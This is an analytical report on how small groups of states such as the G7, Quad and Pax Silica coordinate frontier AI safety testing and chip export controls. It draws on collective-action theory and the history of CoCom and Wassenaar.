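# Small groups of states as venues for frontier AI safety and compute export controls

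## Small groups of states and the two tasks they are asked to do

A minilateral grouping is a small set of states, usually three to about ten, that choose their own members and the issues they cooperate on. The most familiar example is the G7, a club of seven large industrial democracies. Governments now turn to such groups for two tasks in advanced AI. The first is frontier AI safety, which means examining frontier models (general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time) and limiting the harm they can do. The second is compute export control, which means deciding which foreign buyers may obtain compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run those models.

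States worked together in small groups long before the word "minilateralism" existed. *Foreign Policy* traces the practice to the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement from the Second World War. *Minilateralism* (Tirkey, 2021) notes that even the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, the forerunner of current world trade rules, began as talks among the main trading powers, which later brought in other countries. It links the recent spread of small groups to frustration with large ones, above all with the Doha round of trade talks, which governments have been unable to conclude since 2008.

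Writers disagree about how many states a "small" group can include. Tirkey cites a definition that puts the usual number at three or four, while *Tech Minilateralism*, an article from the consultancy StateUp, allows up to about ten. Tirkey also treats a trade agreement among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries as minilateral, on the view that size matters less than whether a group contains the "critical mass" of members for its purpose. That view has some force for AI hardware, since a handful of countries make nearly all of the most specialised machines.

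### How small groups differ from other arrangements

The Quad, in which Australia, India, Japan and the United States discuss security and technology in the Indo-Pacific, is a minilateral grouping in the ordinary sense. The four governments chose one another and set their own agenda, and no other state has a right to join.

On 13 October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada announced a bilateral deal that recommits their national AI institutes to working together on the risks of frontier models and the methods for testing them (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

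A broad forum is open to all or most states. In the United Nations General Assembly, for example, every member has a seat and a vote, regardless of what it contributes to the issue under discussion.

An open coalition has no fixed membership and consists of whichever states will back a text or a cause. In autumn 2026 a coalition of 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier AI models. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United Kingdom.

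A treaty organisation rests on binding law and usually has permanent staff. The World Trade Organization, for example, applies its rules to every member, decides by consensus, and has a binding system for settling disputes. The economist Richard Baldwin, whom Tirkey cites, calls this combination an "impossible trinity" and blames it for the slow pace of trade talks.

These types overlap because they are defined by two separate criteria, who may take part and what holds participants to their commitments. The World Trade Organization, for example, is both broad and treaty-based. A small group can also have a treaty for all or part of its work.

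### The groups that matter for AI

Six groups come up repeatedly in discussions of AI safety and chip controls. Pax Silica, the newest, is a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. The network of national AI institutes links the government bodies that test AI models.

| Group | Members | Founded | Legal basis | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU also attends | 1975, as a group of six | No treaty; leaders' statements | Consensus |
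| AUKUS | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | 2021 | Joint leaders' statement; a separate treaty covers naval nuclear propulsion | Agreement of all three |
| Quad | Australia, India, Japan, United States | 2017, after a first attempt failed in 2007 | No treaty; joint statements | Consensus |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | 1946, with wartime roots | UK–US intelligence agreement and later arrangements | No public voting rule |
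| Pax Silica | Seven founders: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States; more since | 2025 | Non-binding declaration | None in the declaration |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founders: Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 2024 | Non-binding mission statement | Each institute decides what it joins |

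None of the six groups has a published rule that lets a majority bind a minority. A member that dislikes a joint policy can refuse it, or agree and then do little, and the wording of the founding texts often leaves room for both. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), the signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They only "understand the importance of cooperation" on enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technologies, which is the part closest to export control.

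The membership of a small group can change. Pax Silica started with seven signatories in December 2025 and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), so by head count it is already too large to be minilateral. Smaller groups can then form within the larger one. In November 2026, ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They set out a shared understanding of which technologies and infrastructure need protection and resolved to set up working groups.

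A group can also have fixed membership without making binding decisions. The G7's core has been the same seven countries since Russia's exclusion in 2014, but its decisions have no legal force. Its best-known AI product, the Hiroshima process of 2023, led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers. At a G7 lunch in June 2026, the heads of the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch ended with no binding outcome.

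### The first task: frontier AI safety

Three kinds of work make up frontier AI safety as governments practise it.

Testing is the most developed of these. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software or whether it resists requests for dangerous information. A government can run such tests alone if it has the staff and access to the model, but cooperation helps when several governments want to compare results, divide up the work or accept one another's findings. Under the UK–Canada deal, for example, the two sides plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the text of the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They also want security standards that work across both countries.

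In incident reporting, a developer tells a government that a model has caused serious harm or come close to it, and the government decides whom else to warn. The United Kingdom is considering a law that would require developers to report serious incidents, according to Chatham House. Sharing a report abroad is risky because a useful report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. The United Kingdom and Canada intend to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate. This protects the information but keeps it from most of the countries that use the same models.

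The third kind of work is limiting dangerous development by agreeing conditions on what developers may train or release. States have done much less here than they say they intend to. Chatham House describes the autumn 2026 statement on controlling frontier models as "just a call to action" and considers all its signatories arguably middle powers. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, are therefore not among them. The signatories can regulate the use of frontier models on their own territory, but they have little direct control over how American and Chinese firms build them.

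### The second task: compute export control

An export control is a rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. For AI, governments can apply such rules at three points.

The earliest point is chipmaking equipment. The most important machines are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Older ones use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and can still make advanced chips; the newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Equipment controls work slowly because they limit how many good chips the target country can make in later years but leave it with the chips it already owns.

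Controls on finished chips take effect sooner, since a buyer who cannot get them has less computing power straight away. They are also harder to enforce, because chips are small and intermediaries can resell them.

A company can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. Because no chip crosses a border, a rule that covers only the shipment of goods does not apply to this remote access. A government that wants to close this route has to regulate the service or the operator of the data centre.

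At each point, one supplier can replace sales that another is no longer allowed to make, which is called backfill. For example, if the United States bars a sale, a Japanese firm that makes a comparable machine can step in. A government can respond by persuading the other supplier's government to adopt the same rule, or by using an extraterritorial control, which restricts exports by firms in another state. The US foreign direct product rule, for example, extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software.

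### Who holds which step of the chip supply chain

The steps of chip production are spread over a few countries. The United States contributes 37% of the industry's value added worldwide, the largest share of any country, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Devices Industry 2026*. It is strongest in chip design and design software. DIGITIMES (2026) forecast in February that China would overtake Taiwan in design market share during the year. Taiwan leads in fabrication. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, took 70.4% of worldwide contract chipmaking revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce data cited in Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*. South Korea's main strength is memory, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and most of the other large toolmakers, such as Applied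 Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, are American or Japanese. Worldwide equipment sales reached $40.53 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* found the same five leading suppliers as in 2024. China is the largest end-market for chips, and Yole Group reports that its firms are expanding in design, fabrication, packaging and equipment despite the restrictions on them.

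Market share is only a rough guide to the power to block. A customer cut off by one memory maker may find another, but only ASML sells EUV machines. Some states also have less obvious leverage. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, observes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China, although China is the top source of the raw material.

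The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan each hold an important step in the chip supply chain, but none of them is a member of the G7, AUKUS, the Quad or Five Eyes. Pax Silica includes more of these states. South Korea is a founder, and Bean counts Taiwan among the participants in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean also describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which Washington makes separate bilateral agreements with its partners.

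### Long-term coordination and fast-moving problems

Supporters of small groups often credit them with speed. *Minilateralism* (Allen and Yuen, 2026) lists flexibility, speed and a greater sense of common purpose as their attractions. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said that it arose from the need for a more agile structure than the G7 or the G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). But a group that is set up quickly may not act quickly in a crisis, and neither kind of speed guarantees that the group will still be doing its job ten years later.

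Long-term strategic coordination requires years of consistent policy and funding. Examples include joint development of military technology and shared controls on chipmaking equipment, which have most of their effect years after governments adopt them. Budgets and rules must survive elections, changes of leader and quarrels between members, and small groups have failed at this before. The first Quad ended in 2007, when Shinzo Abe resigned as Japan's prime minister and Australia elected Kevin Rudd, who withdrew from the project. Tirkey describes another group, formed by the United States, Japan and South Korea in 1999 to deal with North Korea's nuclear programme, that failed because of strained relations between Tokyo and Seoul. StateUp considers AUKUS more promising because its members gave it a plan with timelines and budgets.

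Fast-moving global issues, such as a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model, require many states to respond together within days or weeks. The response should be measured by how soon after the event states act jointly and how many of the affected states take part. Five states acting overnight would not solve the problem if the same model were running in a hundred other countries.

The G7 had a small trial of this kind in June 2026. President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its advanced models, citing national security. About a week later, at their summit in Evian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for some countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The subject reached the leaders quickly, partly because the summit was already scheduled. They agreed to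 coordinate more closely and asked officials to assess the effects of frontier models on finance, productivity and jobs. The access scheme was still under discussion when the summit closed.

The two AI tasks only partly fit this division between long-term and fast work. Equipment controls are almost entirely long-term work and incident warnings almost entirely fast work, but testing is both. It requires laboratories and trained staff that take years to develop, and it must produce results within the few weeks before a developer releases a new model.

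## What theory predicts about small groups

The theoretical case for small groups starts from the idea of a collective good, a benefit that reaches every member of a group once somebody provides it. With clean air, for example, a driver who doesn't pay for a cleaner car still breathes the better air, so each driver has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this free riding. Governments have the same incentive in AI when they can use another country's safety tests or incident warnings without contributing their own.

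### The smallest group that gains

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a self-interested member of a group will provide a collective good alone if its share of the benefit exceeds the entire cost. Olson calls a group with at least one such member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, no member would provide the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them stops contributing, so the result depends on how they react to one another. In a "latent" group, nobody notices, and members contribute only if someone rewards or coerces them individually.

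Olson gives three reasons why larger groups do worse: each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, it is less likely that a few members gain enough to justify providing it themselves, and everyone is harder to organise. The third matters less for a group that already exists for some other purpose, because it is already organised. This is one reason to use the G7 or Five Eyes for AI rather than found a new group.

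Even small groups provide too little of a collective good. A member that receives a third of the total benefit will stop paying once an extra dollar brings the group less than three dollars, although the group would still gain from spending more. The member with the largest stake spends the most, and the others then have little reason to add anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he thought it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

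The evidence he cites for the general advantage of small groups is modest. At a large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. In another study, groups of five boys generally outperformed groups of twelve. These results suggest that small committees decide more easily, but they provide little evidence on whether sovereign states will contribute to something they could have free.

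Sociologists later challenged the link between size and success. Oliver (2014) points out that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them. The political scientist Russell Hardin offered a way to reconcile the two positions, which is to look at the smallest subgroup that would gain by acting alone and to disregard the size of the whole group. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, had already named this number k. If all members benefit equally and share the cost equally, k is the smallest whole number that satisfies

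k × b > C

where b is the benefit to each member and C is the total cost. With b = 3 and C = 10, three members would gain only 9 between them and four would gain 12, so k = 4. The number of outsiders who benefit without paying makes no difference.

Under this condition, cooperation is worthwhile for k members, but they may still not cooperate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, the subgroup has a collective action problem of its own. It also has no easy way to punish the outsiders, since its members would hurt themselves by withdrawing the good.

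Outsiders can sometimes remove the benefit of an agreement, not just enjoy it for free. In Schelling's examples, shipowners who pay for a lighthouse lose nothing when other ships use its light, but whalers who restrain themselves gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit. A whaling agreement therefore works only if few enough whalers stay outside it. New entrants can also undo an agreement that used to work. Schelling imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels are operating. If 90 of 100 owners agree to sail only a third of the time, they have 30 vessels out at once, and the ten outsiders bring the total to exactly 40. With 120 owners, all of them would have to take part to stay within the limit.

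Export controls resemble the whaling case. Each supplier that withdraws leaves more demand for outside suppliers to fill, and a new manufacturer in a country outside the agreement can undermine it for all its members.

Writers on diplomacy also argued for small groups, but with different reasoning. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word "minilateralism" in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím with popularising it. Naím's 2009 essay recommended finding the "magic number" for each problem, meaning the fewest countries that could have the largest effect on it. A later version from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) gives examples such as the 10 largest polluters and the 20 largest consumers of endangered fish stocks.

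Naím's magic number is the number of countries whose behaviour matters most, whereas Schelling's k is the number that must act together before they benefit from doing so. The ten largest polluters could solve much of the problem, but each may still prefer to let the other nine do it.

### Weakest links, best efforts and sums

The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that most earlier work treated the amount of a collective good as the sum of everyone's contributions. He added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the result equals the smallest contribution, as when landowners on a low-lying island each build a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest. Under the best-shot rule, the result equals the largest contribution, and smaller ones add nothing. The economist Scott Barrett applied this distinction to global problems in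 2007. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country to still have the disease, whereas a single capable country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of everyone.

Export denial is a weakest-link task when several suppliers make interchangeable products, because any one of them can sell what the others withhold. The rule is weaker if that supplier cannot increase production quickly or makes a worse product, since each refusal by another supplier then still reduces what the buyer gets. Where there is only one supplier, as with ASML's EUV machines, no other supplier can replace what it withholds.

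Developing evaluation methods is mostly a best-effort task. Once one institute has devised a reliable test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, others can adopt it with little effort, and a second, weaker test adds little. Running the tests is closer to a summed task, because there are many models and each institute that tests some of them increases the number examined.

Incident warning is also mainly a summed task. Each country sees the failures on its own territory, so each additional country that reports adds information, and the other reports are still useful if one country doesn't take part. Sometimes a single report of a serious flaw is enough to alert everyone. The response can be a weakest-link task if attackers can operate from whichever country has done least.

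Participants have less incentive to free ride under the weakest-link rule, where holding back lowers the result for them too, than under the best-shot rule, where they can wait for someone stronger to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, having participants contribute in sequence. As predicted, they found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Players in an experiment have much less at stake than governments, but the result suggests that institutes will be tempted to leave method development to whichever of them is best funded.

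Another difficulty with weakest-link tasks is that nobody wants to do more than the least willing participant. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that when each participant knows only its own costs, there are several stable outcomes, and even the best is inefficient. Governments deciding on export controls are in a similar position, since none knows exactly how much lost business another will tolerate. Institutions may help. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design self-enforcing arrangements that increase cooperation on milder versions of both the weakest-link and best-shot problems.

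### Illustration: suppliers and a restricted buyer

In an example with invented numbers, three suppliers each earn 9 from sales to a buyer that all three would like to restrict. Each values full denial at 12, but denial is worth nothing to any of them if even one supplier sells.

| What the other two do | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from selling to own customers only | Payoff from selling and also taking one rival's trade |
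|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| At least one sells | 0 | 9 | 9 or more |

Suppose first that a supplier can keep only its own customers, perhaps because its factory is already at full capacity. If it expects the other two to refuse, it gets 12 by refusing and 9 by selling, so it refuses too. If it expects either of them to sell, it expects denial to fail whatever it does, so it gets 0 by refusing and 9 by selling, and it sells. It is therefore stable for all three to refuse and also for all three to sell, so three suppliers that all prefer denial may still end up selling because each doubts the others.

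A supplier that sells is certain to get 9, while one that refuses gets 12 only if all the others refuse too. It will therefore refuse only if it thinks the chance of all the others refusing is above 75%. With two rivals that decide independently, it must be about 87% sure that each will refuse. With nine, it must be about 97% sure of each. This is a reason to expect larger groups of suppliers to have trouble cooperating even when no member wants to cheat.

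The problem changes when a supplier can backfill, because taking over one rival's trade earns it 18 instead of the 12 it gets from full denial. It will then sell even if it is certain that the others will refuse. Schelling distinguishes these two kinds of situation. In the first, a good outcome sustains itself once everyone confidently expects it, and consultation may be enough to reach it. In the second, the members need an enforceable contract or some other compulsion. In this illustration, a penalty just above 6 would be enough to keep each of the three from selling.

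A fourth supplier that also earns 9 but values denial at only 2 will sell even without backfill, and it needs a payment or penalty of at least 7 to make refusal worthwhile. The other three each gain 3 by moving from sales to full denial, so they could pay 7 out of their combined gain of 9. But the fourth supplier knows that denial will fail without it and can ask for nearly the whole 9. Olson noticed the same problem in price-fixing agreements, which usually need every firm to take part and so give any holdout great bargaining power. If the fourth supplier can also take a rival's trade, it gives up 18 in return for 2 and needs at least 16, which the others cannot pay out of their gains. They would have to rely on a penalty, which can cost less than a payment because nobody has to impose it if the threat works, but the threat must be believable.

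The illustration treats each supplier as a single decision-maker. In practice, a firm loses the sales while its government gains the security benefit, so a government may have to compensate or overrule its own industry before it can make commitments to its allies.

### Depth against breadth

A group that adds members usually has to accommodate states that want to do less. Suppose five states are willing to accept limits of strictness at most 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2. If they must all adopt the same limit and each has a veto, the strictest limit they can agree on is 2, for a total of 10 across the five. The three most willing states could agree on 8 by themselves, for a total of 24.

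In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed a way to ease this trade-off over time. They argued that a group can reach a deeper agreement if it starts with the most committed states and admits others in stages than if it opens to everyone at the start. The early members set a demanding rule, and other states join later when they prefer membership on those terms to staying outside. The theory supports small groups as a first step towards larger ones, but it depends on the founders refusing to relax the rule to recruit faster.

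Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If each state can commit to its own level, a new member that does little need not weaken the others' commitments. The five states above would then reach a total of 33.

His reply works well for summed tasks. Institutes with small budgets can test one or two models while larger ones test ten, and the network gains from both. The reply does not work for export denial, where a commitment of 2 from one capable supplier sets the level for the whole group. A small group that leaves out such a supplier has the same problem, because its deep agreement covers only part of the market.

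### Clubs and penalties for outsiders

A group can discourage free riding by offering members a benefit that outsiders cannot have, which economists call a club good. Access to advanced chips can be a club good, because a government can license sales to members and refuse them to others. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe also protects non-members, so it is not a club good.

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus combined the two kinds of good in a model of climate policy. Members of his climate club agree to reduce emissions and impose a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In the model, no large coalition with ambitious targets is stable without the tariff, but a fairly small tariff makes joining less costly than staying out for many countries.

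*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a comparable arrangement for AI, in which a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to obtain certification. The review also discusses a reward, an international research initiative that would pool members' money and talent. According to the review, other states would have a powerful incentive to sign if the leading AI countries, such as the United States and China, adopted such an agreement.

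That condition is hard to meet because a club can only threaten outsiders with the loss of something they need and cannot easily get elsewhere. In the supplier illustration, the fourth supplier would join if exclusion made it lose more than 7, but a club with a small market or ordinary technology could not impose such a loss. Penalties also reduce the members' own trade and give outsiders a reason to build a rival supply chain. If the outsiders succeed, the penalty stops working and more suppliers must cooperate.

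### The fragmentation objection

A world with many small groups may suit powerful states better than weak ones. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states prefer many narrow agreements in international law to a few broad ones, because weaker states then find it hard to trade support across issues and form a common front. Powerful states can also move a subject to a new forum when the old one becomes too responsive to other states.

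This concern is older than the current enthusiasm for minilateralism. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, recalls that the United States defined multilateralism after 1945 partly by its opposition to bilateral and discriminatory deals, which people believed gave the strong more leverage over the weak. The separate agreements between Washington and its partners in Pax Silica resemble what Benvenisti and Downs describe. That does not establish a motive, since a government in a hurry might choose the same design. *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a post about Naím's essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, added that the debate had all but ignored questions of legality.

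In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied the question to AI by comparing a central international organisation with a collection of separate ones. A central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work, and it could discourage states from shopping around for the most convenient forum. But it might be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one that states could not easily change might be worse than fragmentation. Their argument supports small groups only if someone monitors whether the separate groups come to fit together or leave important gaps.

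### Recent models of AI agreements

Formal work from 2025 and 2026 on AI agreements has concentrated on two rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that must choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. In the model, pausing is completely safe and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on how far one state is ahead, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how bad a loss of control would be and how uncertain it is that either state can succeed.

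The model has four outcomes. When both states think a loss of control would be harmful enough, each pauses out of self-interest. When they expect little harm, and especially when neither is ahead, both race. In the third, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust, as it does for the suppliers without backfill. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

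These results depend heavily on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues derive the 15% figure from surveys of researchers and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. In this model, a government that considers the risk negligible would race even if the true danger were great.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler model to examine which agreements would last, based on how much the first state to break an agreement would improve its chance of winning the race. The paper suggests that this gain may be smaller under an agreement that relies on verification, even though a state could abandon it suddenly. Such an agreement also becomes more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that ends it gives up more safety.

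Both papers are about two sides, so they apply more directly to a US–China agreement than to a group of five or seven allies. Neither gives a value for k in AI safety or export control.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These models can show which outcomes are stable for given payoffs. But governments do not publish how much they value denial, and an analyst who chooses the payoffs after the event can make almost any result fit. Most of the models also leave out time, so they cannot show whether a group will respond to an incident in days or keep a control in place for a decade. The supplier illustration, for example, has a single round of decisions, while real suppliers decide again every year and can respond to a defection by selling too. The threat of doing so may deter a defector, but carrying it out would end the denial.

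Four predictions are nevertheless specific enough to compare with the record:

1. Export controls should last longer when they cover every supplier that could fill the gap. Once a capable supplier sells freely, firms in the other countries should press their governments to let them sell too.
2. A supplier state that sees little security benefit in a control should join after it receives a payment or faces a penalty, and appeals to shared values alone should rarely be enough.
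3. One or two well-funded institutes should produce most of the new evaluation methods in any network, however many members it has.
4. Common commitments should become weaker as a group grows, unless its members may commit to different levels.

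## Earlier export control regimes: CoCom, Wassenaar and the coalition against Russia

Western governments have coordinated export controls since 1949, so the predictions about suppliers, penalties and group size can be tested against a long record. The first coordinating body was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted sales to the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. The larger and looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a US-led coalition imposed controls on Russia outside Wassenaar, of which Russia is a member.

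### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979). It grew to at most 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. It had no treaty and probably no written agreement. Members put its decisions into national law but had no legal duty to do so.

CoCom's members kept it secret until 1953, when the US government disclosed its existence to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not cooperating. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, explains that secrecy protected European governments from opposition at home and from Soviet retaliation. CoCom never published its lists, so researchers had to reconstruct them by comparing national ones.

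CoCom had one list for munitions, one for nuclear items and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods on it unless they obtained an exception. They could sell some other goods up to a fixed quantity, and others as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

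Members reviewed the lists every three or four years. For the 1979 review, each government had to submit its proposals at least four months in advance, and the others could reply with counterproposals. Delegates then negotiated in two rounds, and a draft that everyone accepted took effect after 60 days. Since all members had to agree, any one of them could block an item from being added to the lists or removed from them.

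The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 118 by July 1958 and had 149 in 1976. These estimates give only a rough idea of how strict the controls were, because one entry could cover a single machine or a whole class of machines.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied through its own government. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests, and each government recommended full approval, partial approval or refusal. A single objection blocked the sale. Decisions were due within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension if needed.

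In practice, members refused few requests, turning down 101 of 5,322 (just under 2%) between 1974 and 1977. The United States made more than a third of all requests and had none refused. It was also the main objector, and in 1977 it opposed 30 of the 31 sales that CoCom refused.

The veto could have mattered despite the low refusal rate, because firms had little reason to apply for sales they expected Washington to block. Refused requests also tended to be larger, averaging about $670,000 in 1976, compared with about $180,000 for approved ones. But some of the most contentious sales never came before CoCom. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt directly with other governments at the highest political level. A government could also override a refusal by claiming a national interest exception, though a State Department official said this had happened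 only about 12 times in 30 years.

### What held CoCom together and what strained it

American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but it never did so. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether this was because the law had deterred sales or because presidents, who could make exceptions, had wanted to avoid a quarrel.

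By 1955 trade with the East was worth more than American aid, yet CoCom lasted for almost another forty years. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, whose *Economic Containment* (1992) Casey quotes, attributes this partly to CoCom telling each government what the others were refusing to sell. A government could then see whether its own industry's sacrifice was worthwhile or whether a neighbour was quietly taking the business. The suppliers without backfill in the earlier illustration lacked this reassurance.

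CoCom members never fully agreed on what the controls were for. The United States often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, while the Europeans, who traded more with the East, wanted to restrict only goods with a clear military use. The Korean War and the Soviet atomic bomb brought them together for a few years, but by the mid-1950s the European view had largely prevailed.

Officials in Bonn and Paris also complained about American delays. US auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States held up more cases than other members, and for longer. Some foreign businessmen suspected the United States of protecting American firms from competition. French officials thought commercial rivalry affected other members too, and that a country would oppose a sale until its own firms could offer the same product.

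The United States also kept controls that went beyond CoCom's, which gave its allies an opportunity to supply what it withheld. In July 1978, President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

CoCom depended on each government to check what its own firms sold. The best-known failure involved milling machines that could shape smoother, quieter propellers for Soviet submarines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) dates the first sale to April 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, supplied four machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could control movement along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, provided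 the computer controls. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines for another $10.7 million.

CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Both companies had their governments' approval, but they had described the equipment as a less capable type that the rules allowed. Accounts differ on how the deception was discovered. In one, an employee of a trading company involved in the sale informed CoCom. In another, the US Department of Defense became suspicious when Soviet submarines grew quieter.

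CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so the penalties came from Japan and Norway. In May 1987, six years after the first sale, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. It also barred C. Itoh, the trading house that brokered the deal, from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. Two senior executives of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. In March 1988 a Japanese court found Toshiba Machine and two of its executives guilty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. According to The Christian Science Monitor, heavy American pressure and public exposure led the Japanese government to investigate and prosecute the companies. Once the impact of the leak became clear, the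 government also overhauled its export control system and toughened the criminal penalties for violations.

Nobody has established how much harm the sale did. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the machines arrived.

Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Machines weighing more than 200 tonnes got through on false paperwork, so agreement among governments was clearly not enough without inspection and enforcement in each country.

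### Wassenaar: more members and no veto over sales

By 1991, support for controls on civilian goods with military uses was eroding, according to the US National Academies. After the Soviet collapse, European governments wanted to bring Russia into the world economy. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. The Vienna-based Wassenaar Arrangement began with 33 states, as Molnár (2026) recalled in *General Debate Statement*. It now has 42 members, including Russia, India and Turkey, but not China.

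Wassenaar kept CoCom's practice of agreeing lists by consensus but not its control over individual sales. Each member decides for itself whether to license an export. A member may have to notify or consult another that has already refused the same sale, but it does not need that member's permission. Wassenaar also names no target country, whereas CoCom existed to restrict exports to a specific group of states.

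The consequences soon appeared in sales to China. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the licence applications for machine tools going to Chinese users, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The theory predicts this pattern when a capable supplier is free to sell. But the figures come from a trade magazine whose readers were losing orders, and the American and European applications may have been for different machines.

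Reaching consensus on the lists became a serious problem after 2022. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that Russian vetoes had since prevented members from agreeing on controls for quantum technology, advanced chipmaking tools and industrial 3D printing. Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders mostly learn about such vetoes from the governments that oppose them.

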